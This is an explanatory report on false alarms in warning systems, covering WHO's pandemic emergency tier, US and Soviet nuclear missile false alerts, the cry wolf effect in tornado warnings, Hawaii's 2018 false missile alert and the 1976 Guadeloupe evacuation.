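The main change to the alert system is a new top tier, the *pandemic emergency*. It applies only to an event that is already a public health emergency of international concern, comes from a communicable disease and meets all of these conditions:

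- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

Whenever the Director-General declares an emergency, he or she must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. In an early decision of this kind, Tedros and the committee both concluded that the Ebola epidemic of 2026 was not one.

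The amendments also added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to the events that Annex 2 requires officials to assess. The first cases in Wuhan fit this description, but a state must still answer yes to two of the annex's questions before it has to notify WHO. The deadline for notification remains 24 hours. Other amendments require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations and commit WHO to helping countries obtain vaccines and other supplies in an emergency. They also create a committee to support implementation, but it has no power to punish states that break the rules.

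Eleven states rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they had not finished their domestic approval procedures, and most said they would withdraw their rejections afterwards. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, chiefly concern about sovereignty. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, the US health secretary and secretary of state (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025) presented the American rejection as a defence of Americans in the international system.

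The sovereignty objection to the new tier is weak, because WHO's recommendations remain non-binding in a pandemic emergency. The rejections also leave the earlier rules in place, so a state that does not recognise a pandemic emergency still has to treat the same event as a public health emergency of international concern. But the split could cause confusion during a crisis about which obligations apply to which states.

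### A level above or a level below

One argument for a level above the emergency is that governments seemed to respond more strongly to the word "pandemic" in March 2020 than to the emergency declaration in January. Giving the word a legal definition makes its use less arbitrary. A higher level also lets states reserve expensive commitments for the worst events. The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty WHO's members adopted in May 2025, uses the same definition. Under its planned system for sharing pathogens and benefits, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency.

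The argument against adding a higher level of emergency is that the delays in 2014, 2019 and January 2020 all occurred before WHO had declared even an ordinary emergency, and a higher level does not lower that threshold. It may also encourage governments to treat an ordinary emergency as a reason to wait. The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before the worst harm occurs, perhaps on the same day as an ordinary emergency. But a committee that could not agree on an ordinary emergency in January 2020 would have been unlikely to support a pandemic emergency.

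Member states considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency but needed WHO's recommendations. Algeria, in its letter accepting the amendments, nevertheless welcomed an early warning mechanism below the emergency level, which the final text does not contain. The history of late declarations supports this lower level more than the higher one, provided that the lower level led mainly to modest steps such as sharing samples, checking supplies and sending investigators. WHO would also have needed clearer permission to circulate what states had told it in confidence, and that permission might have made some states slower to notify.

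The 2026 Ebola declaration shows that the existing category of international health emergency can serve as an early alert, without a new alert level. This depends on a Director-General willing to act on a handful of confirmed cases, and it is much easier when the affected governments agree, as those of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda did.

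## False alarms when the response could itself be a catastrophe: missile warning

A needless response to a missile alert could start a nuclear war, while a needless tsunami evacuation causes lost wages and traffic jams. Leaders also have far less time to respond to a missile alert. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take less than ten. In 1979 a US president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, later US defense secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

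The cost-loss rule sets a very high threshold for such an order, because launching missiles does not stop the ones already in flight. Suppose launching would reduce a country's losses in a real attack by a hundredth, while launching on a false alarm would cause a war as bad as that attack. The odds of a real attack must then exceed 100 to 1, a probability above 99%. If launching would reduce the losses by a tenth, the threshold is still 91%.

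Supporters of a rapid launch argue that it also deters attack, a benefit this calculation leaves out. An enemy has less reason to attack if it expects the other side's missiles to leave before they can be destroyed. But this is a reason to have the policy, and it has to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch in all the years when nobody attacks. A country with submarines that would survive a first strike can also wait, because it can retaliate later.

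Cheap, reversible steps, such as starting a bomber's engines, can have a much lower threshold.

### From a flash to a conference

The American system of about 1980 is the best documented because two senators investigated it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980). Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor and compared it with earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then tracked the missile. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, which passed its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, a reserve in Maryland and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts.

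If the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. There were three levels:

| Conference | Who joined | What could follow | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | Evaluation of the signal | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, such as launching airborne command posts | 4 |
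| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | A decision on how to respond | 0 |

Officers were therefore evaluating a possible threat to North America about twice a week. The detectors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and because real attacks were so rare, almost everything they picked up was harmless.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning and later told his superior that it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980)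 told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences resulted from faults in NORAD's computers.

### What a second kind of sensor adds

Commanders look for confirmation from both satellites and radars before they treat an attack as real. The military calls this *dual phenomenology* because the two sensors respond to different physical effects. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, but the Moon would not have looked like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite. Satellites can mistake sunlight on high clouds for a flame, and radar would not detect a missile there.

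Suppose satellites falsely show an attack once a year on average, radars do the same, and each false signal lasts ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the expected number of overlaps per year is

rate of satellite errors × rate of radar errors × (duration of one + duration of the other).

Here that is 1 × 1 × 20 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00004 per year, so the two would falsely agree about once in 26,000 years.

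If one false signal in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that combines their data, false agreement happens about once in 100 years, and more than 99% of the benefit of independence is lost. Halving each sensor's separate errors would make coincidences four times rarer, but the shared fault would still produce a false warning of attack about once a century. Only removing the shared cause, or checking the sensors by a route that avoids it, would make much difference.

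The rule also uses up warning time. Satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile and the northern radars about 15, so waiting for the radars takes nearly half the lead time. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time to wait. Two sensors can also correctly detect a rocket that is harmless, so officers still need to know what it is.

### November 1979: a simulated attack

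On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system, which automatically passed it to other command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several posts showed the same attack because they were all receiving the same simulation.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter the official account in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, since the scenario was designed to look real. But within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw inconsistencies, because they also had data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Brown wrote that a threat assessment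 conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts of what else happened conflict. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his message was secret and Carter could check it. The account of bomber crews boarding may come from the alarms of June 1980, when crews did board.

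The sources disagree more seriously about NORAD. According to the headline of a 2020 National Security Archive document release, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. In Brown's account, NORAD noticed problems in about a minute. If the headline is right, the command responsible for judging the threat believed in it after others had good evidence against it.

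Nobody fully explained how the test software reached the live displays, although newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without notice had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later, a different fault produced three more false alarms. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. The messages used the format of a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

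On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles and the reserve post's showed 9,000, both for only a few seconds. Nobody acted. On 3 June the fault lasted much longer. The times below come from Hart and Goldwater and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), counted from the first false display at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington:

- **0 minutes:** Strategic Air Command sees two submarine missiles, and 200 after 18 seconds. NORAD, when asked, sees none.
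- **Under 2 minutes:** Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then clears, and the crews shut the engines down but stay on board.
- **6 minutes:** The display at Strategic Air Command shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- **12 minutes:** The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that have all supposedly landed already.
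- **32 minutes:** The threat assessment conference ends. Strategic Air Command ends its own alert a minute later.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The random fault was easier to recognise as a false alarm than the realistic scenario of the previous November.

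According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the second level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step automatically triggered further protective measures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers because their own display received data by another route and nothing showed them what they were transmitting. On 6 June, the error recurred while they were running the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. A software patch was supposed to catch the error, but Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines a second time.

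Engineers then removed the missile count from the test message and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting crews. A memorandum from Brzezinski, the national security adviser, describes a permanent telephone link for overriding false computer signals. All these measures gave officers a way to check a warning without relying on the equipment that had produced it. In 1985, however, Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that false events were continuing and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically. Two displays could therefore disagree for harmless reasons, which made disagreement a less reliable sign of a fault.

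The best-known story from this period is probably about the June alarm. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. Gates dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The November alarm came during the morning in Washington, while the June alarm came before 3 a.m. and produced figures close to those in the story.

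### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet warning bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The system had entered service the year before, although not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov worked on its software and knew its weaknesses.

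Petrov reported the alarm as false. As Physics Today explains, he reasoned that the United States would begin a war with a huge attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached the satellite at an unlucky angle. If so, all five "launches" had the same cause, and the four later reports added almost no evidence to the first.

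The radars provided an independent check, but only after a delay. Petrov could reason from the number of missiles immediately, but his reasoning assumed that an American first strike would involve many more than five. If the same fault had produced several hundred false launches, that assumption would have supported the alarm. A planner who expected the Americans to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders would also have seen five launches as consistent with an attack.

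### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. The rocket was larger and flew higher than earlier ones from the site, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind their radars, so Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles offered little reassurance.

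Warning officers passed the alarm up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase linked him to his commanders and allowed him to authorise a launch. Tracking soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Svalbard after about 24 minutes.

The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, but the officers did not know it was harmless. Although Norway's foreign ministry had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, the notice never reached the radar crews.

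A notification can therefore meet every diplomatic requirement without helping the officer at the screen. The Norwegian notice also covered several weeks, because the scientists were waiting for suitable conditions, so even if the crews had received it, they would have had to decide whether this rocket was the one announced. A same-day message giving the launch time and expected path, acknowledged by the warning centre itself, would have been much more useful.

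### How close did these alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States never came close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They judged that people had assessed the false data correctly, and that starting bomber engines was a sensible precaution that led to nothing further without orders from senior leaders. After the November 1979 incident, Brown had likewise told Carter that it was reassuring overall. But by June the new alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

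In work summarised by the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan disputes that reassurance, arguing that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also argues that officials learned less than they should have because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of a badly designed organisation. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security analyst, adds that by the late 1970s American plans included launching while under attack, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

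Both sides can accept that no one convened the final conference with the president in any of the American alarms, and that several steps remained before a launch. But a system that works in calm times may fail in a crisis, because people start from a higher estimate of the danger. If a signal is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times, it raises the odds of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000, and officers will look for a fault. If a crisis has already raised the odds to one in 1,000, the same signal makes them even. Fear of attack can also lead everyone who evaluates the data to make the same error.

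The 1983 false alarm is harder to dismiss than those of 1979 and 1980. The KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and senior Soviet officials feared one under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Petrov stopped a false report from gaining credibility, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with it. The popular claim that he may have prevented an all-out nuclear war, repeated in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, overstates one officer's part, because he could not launch anything and his superiors would also have seen that the radars showed no missiles.

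The evidence for the 1995 alarm is thinner, because Russia has released nothing comparable to the American memos. Some analysts rank this alarm among the most dangerous, since it is the only one of the four known to have reached a president as it happened. Others point out that relations with the West were fairly good and that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reasons to dramatise the incident. The briefcase is evidence that the alarm reached him, but not that he considered launching.

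Protective steps can themselves be dangerous if the other side can see them. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. A US defense official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Hotlines and launch notices

The Washington–Moscow hotline dates from 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet embassy in Washington had sent urgent messages through a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline carried text, not speech, and leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl notes that its value is hard to measure, because most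 crisis messages are secret and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without it.

Later agreements specified what the two countries had to tell each other:

| Agreement | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of a nuclear accident, or of unidentified objects on warning systems, if it could risk war; advance notice of launches beyond national territory towards the other country |
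| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | A permanently staffed office in each capital for sending standard notifications |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area |
| Joint data exchange centre, 2000 | American and Russian officers in Moscow sharing warning data on launches worldwide; never opened |

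The 1971 agreement did little to calm Moscow in 1979. Five days after the November alarm, once American newspapers had reported it, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Almost three weeks later, a mid-level official delivered a reply that described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting and worried that officials had become complacent about false alerts.

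The 1988 agreement handles test launches better because it covers all long-range ballistic missiles, whichever direction they fly. It did not cover the Norwegian rocket, a research vehicle belonging to a third country. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, extends advance notice to space rockets and many more states, but China has not joined.

The joint centre was the most ambitious response to the 1995 false alarm. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement in June 2000, a few months after officers from both countries had watched for false alarms together in Colorado at the turn of the millennium. The project stalled over taxes and legal liability, and then over worsening relations. The centre would have helped most with an unexplained rocket from a third country, or a faulty satellite in a calm period. It might have helped much less in a severe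 crisis, since a government planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring data. The same doubt applies to any hotline message denying a launch.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under it, mostly about routine movements of missiles and bombers, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the daily exchanges broke down. The hotline, the risk reduction centres and the 1971 and 1988 agreements did not expire with the treaty. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The rules most relevant to a false missile warning therefore survived, but each country lost much of the background information that helps it recognise the other's normal activity.

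### A false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, claims that a more recent American false alarm, which did not involve missile warning, could have led to human extinction. The account comes from a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Neither the commentary nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds an independent source.

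Four anonymous sources told CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called it off after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment.

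CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and none of the three accounts reports any change in the alert level of nuclear forces. A forced boarding could have caused a serious confrontation, but the claim that war was close rests on one unnamed person's judgement. As in November 1979, many commands received the same information, but this did not give any of them a second source.

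## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The *cry wolf effect* occurs when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false. Officials often give it as a reason to hold back an alert. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to show both that people responded less and that false alarms were the cause.

Two other problems can look like the cry wolf effect. *Alert fatigue* comes from receiving too many messages, whether or not they are correct. If two towns each receive ten flood alerts in a year, all correct in one and all false in the other, fatigue would lower the response in both towns, but the cry wolf effect would lower it only in the town with false alerts. People may also distrust the sender for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as dislike of the government. Better detection would help with the cry wolf effect but do little about fatigue or this kind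 of distrust.

Researchers have not always distinguished warning fatigue, which comes from too many warnings, from the cry-wolf effect, which comes from false alarms. Mackie's (2013) thesis on Australian bushfires, *Warning Fatigue*, uses both terms for the result of being over-warned. According to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, weariness was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. Mackie linked it to unofficial warnings, such as winter news reports about the season ahead. That timing suggests the weariness came from hearing too much about fire rather than from repeated false alarms.

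### Experiments with shocks and salted roads

Breznitz (1984) describes the classic experiments in *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, built up the threat in stages, and cancelled it for some of them before threatening them again. Those volunteers were less afraid the second time. In one version, volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first stage began, so people who doubt a warning at the outset may be unlikely to act on it later. But the volunteers knew only what the experimenter told them, while people facing a real storm can look out of the window or ring a neighbour.

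LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms directly. Students managed a town's roads over 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most of the students received a computer's advice each night. Depending on the group, it recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of recommendations that were false alarms ranged from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

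Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 2.3 in the group with the most false alarms and 2.8 in the group with the fewest, which is a small cry wolf effect. Students followed the advice most closely when the threshold was 20% or 30%, and less closely at 10% and 40%, so compliance did not rise steadily as false alarms fell. The advice at 40% was the worst of the four, so students who ignored it may have been judging well. That cannot explain the lower compliance at 10%, because following the advice there would have cost no more on average than following it at 30%. Among students who received only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

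### Three studies of American tornadoes

Tornado warnings in the United States offer a better test of real behaviour, because they are common and about three-quarters of them are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio in the area each one struck. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after controlling for other influences, including the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning.

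Deaths matter more than survey answers, but they are indirect evidence because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas where tornadoes are hard to predict may also differ from other areas in ways the statistics do not fully capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The study's coefficients imply that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution until others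 confirm the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not confirm that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. It used four online surveys, conducted in 2016, of more than 4,000 residents of 12 south-eastern US states. The actual share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten percentage points in their estimate of the false alarm rate. Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

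### Why the results conflict

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of acting fell by 18% for every ten-point rise in the actual false alarm ratio, while the margins of error in the surveys by Lim and colleagues allow for a fall of at most about 6%. But the south-eastern counties were a poor place to look for an effect. Their average ratio was about 87%, and nearly a third of the respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The average respondent's county had received only about 13 warnings in that time, so part of the difference between counties was due to luck, which can hide a real effect.

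The studies also measured different things. People's beliefs about how often false alarms occur are almost unrelated to the actual rate. Respondents to Lim and colleagues estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the ratio was above half in most areas. The National Weather Service does not announce when a warning has proved false, so people have to judge for themselves. It is unclear how the ratio could influence people who do not know it. They may remember particular false alarms without counting them, or some other feature of the counties may lead to both more false alarms and less sheltering.

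Stated intentions also confuse the question, because they do not show what people would do when a siren sounds. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to heed the next warning after a false alarm, but 38% said they would second-guess it. Trainor and colleagues have a better measure of behaviour because they asked about an event only weeks old, but it still relies on people's own accounts.

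Near misses also distort the count of false alarms. A tornado warning is officially false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. People who see a funnel cloud pass overhead, or a wrecked town just outside the warned area, may still think the warning was right, while those at the far end of a large county may regard an officially correct warning as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning of something that failed to happen, and 35% described a warning with no good cause. An agency could lose credibility by issuing warnings without good cause, yet lose little when a reasonable warning is followed by no event.

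False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to act on later tornado warnings, but they are probably not the main reason people fail to shelter. In both surveys, false alarms and personal characteristics together explained less than a fifth of the variation in who acted.

### Stating the probability

Telling people how uncertain a warning is can limit the effect. LeClerc and Joslyn told some groups the probability of frost along with the advice. At the best threshold, 20%, this improved compliance and reduced the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so including the probability eliminated almost half the avoidable cost. If an agency gives a 25% chance of frost and the night stays mild, people have less reason to feel misled than if it had only told them to salt the roads.

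Stating a probability can also backfire when the number is low. In an earlier version of the experiment, students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was above 17%. When it was between 17% and 23%, those who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because they took a figure like 20% as a reason to do nothing. For catastrophes, the right threshold may be 1% or lower, so a message that gives such a figure should also state the recommended action and what is at stake. However, explaining the cost-loss arithmetic to the students did not improve their decisions.

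### Hawaii, 2018: a false alert and a late correction

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert that a ballistic missile was approaching. The alert told people to seek shelter and said that this was not a drill. It was sent during a drill in which a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency tested the incoming shift with a recorded message. The recording contained the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". An officer who later said he had believed the attack was real sent the live alert, which one person could do alone.

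Within about three minutes, the agency had confirmed with the US military that there was no missile. It cancelled the alert at 8:12, but this only stopped the system from sending it to more phones and did not notify people who had already received it. The agency denied the threat on social media at 8:20, but it had no prepared correction for phones, and staff consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency about which kind of message to use. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the original alert, while a missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive.

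Some people sheltered in bathrooms or garages, and others rang their families to say goodbye. Many first tried to find out whether the alert was real, or did not know where to go. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared Twitter posts from the 38 minutes of the alert with posts from the next 38 minutes. During the alert, people posting were mostly trying to understand, check and share the news. New themes after the correction included anger at the authorities, distrust of them and complaints about not knowing how to respond.

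People expressed distrust on social media after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, but there has been no later missile alert to test whether they would respond less. The nearest evidence is from July 2025, when tsunami sirens sounded in Hawaii and enough people left to jam the roads, despite the false missile alert and a long history of harmless tsunamis. Response had therefore not collapsed, but it may have declined somewhat, since nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the false alert.

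Afterwards, Hawaii required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism about both the message and its sender. A fast correction also reduces the harm of the false alarm, regardless of its effect on trust.

### Adding lost trust to the cost of an alert

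The cost-loss rule can take account of lost trust. Suppose an alert costs C and prevents a loss of B if everyone responds. A false alarm lowers later response by a share d, and N real events are likely before people forget it. The expected future loss from one false alarm is then d × N × B, and an alert is worthwhile when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × d × N × B.

Let C be $1 million and B $100 million. Without a cry wolf effect, the threshold is 1%. Now suppose each false alarm lowers later response by one percentage point, and people remember it for ten years:

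| Hazard | Real events expected in ten years | Fall in response | Future loss per false alarm | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 | 1 point | $1 million | 2.0% |
| Once in 500 years | 0.02 | 1 point | $20,000 | 1.0% |
| Once in 500 years | 0.02 | 50 points | $1 million | 2.0% |

For the common hazard, a one-point fall in response after a false alarm doubles the threshold. For the rare hazard, the same fall hardly changes the threshold, because people will probably have forgotten the false alarm by the time the next real event comes. A false alarm would have to halve the response to double the threshold for the rare hazard. The concern that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is therefore a weaker argument for a high threshold when the hazard is rare, unless the agency expects to issue many false alarms within a few years.

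If several hazards share an alert channel, N should include all of them, because someone who turns off phone alerts after a false missile warning will also miss the next flood warning. Failing to warn of a real event can also damage trust, which is a reason to lower the threshold again, though only slightly when p is small.

American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This led to fewer false alarms, but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. Warning a smaller area avoids some of this trade-off. From 1996 to 2004, when warnings covered whole counties, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under them, at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to *The Time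 Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*.

### Alarms that sound once in a generation

People who live where tornadoes are common have seen some warnings come true, but with a rare catastrophe, a false alarm may be the only alarm anyone remembers. Suppose people start out thinking that a siren is equally likely to have any level of reliability. After n false alarms and no real ones, they should put the chance that the next alarm is real at 1/(n + 2). One false alarm reduces it from a half to a third, and eight reduce it to a tenth. One false alarm would change their minds much less if they already had good reason to trust the siren.

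The town of Carnation, in Washington State, has had eight false alarms from a siren meant to warn of the failure of a dam upstream. The first lasted more than 40 minutes. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else was coming. This is an anecdote about faulty equipment, but it concerns actual behaviour and a rare hazard. People who have lost trust in the siren can still be wrong to stay, because going uphill takes little effort and is worth doing even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the dam has failed.

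The evidence from frequent hazards applies most directly to the professionals who monitor rare ones. A member of the public may hear one missile alert in a lifetime, while American duty officers held thousands of conferences on possible launches in 18 months. Operators often respond slowly or not at all to warnings of rare dangers because most of them are false, according to Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995). For these hazards, the cry wolf effect could therefore delay alerts to the public.

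## Uncertain estimates and disagreement: who decides

In August 1976 French officials evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, and kept most of them away for over three months. No major eruption followed. Steam explosions had begun in July, and scientists argued in public about what they meant. Some had found what they took to be fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of rising magma, while others thought it was old rock. They also disagreed about how likely a major eruption was and whether the risk justified an evacuation.

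These were separate disagreements about the facts, the likelihood of harm, and how much risk justifies an alarm. More data can settle the first two, though not always in time. Later laboratory work showed that the glass was not fresh, and a few more weeks of readings can bring estimates of an eruption's likelihood closer together. More data cannot settle the third, because two people who both put the chance at 5% may still disagree about evacuation if one gives more weight to the lives at risk and the other to lost homes and income.

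One way to tell whether people disagree about the probability or about how to act on it is to ask each of them what they would do if the probability were known to be exactly 5%. If they would all do the same thing, better evidence could settle the disagreement. Otherwise someone has to make a value judgement, and expertise in volcanoes doesn't give anyone special authority to make it. Warning systems mainly assign that judgement to several teams that must agree, an expert committee, one official, or a formula fixed in advance.

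### Teams that must agree

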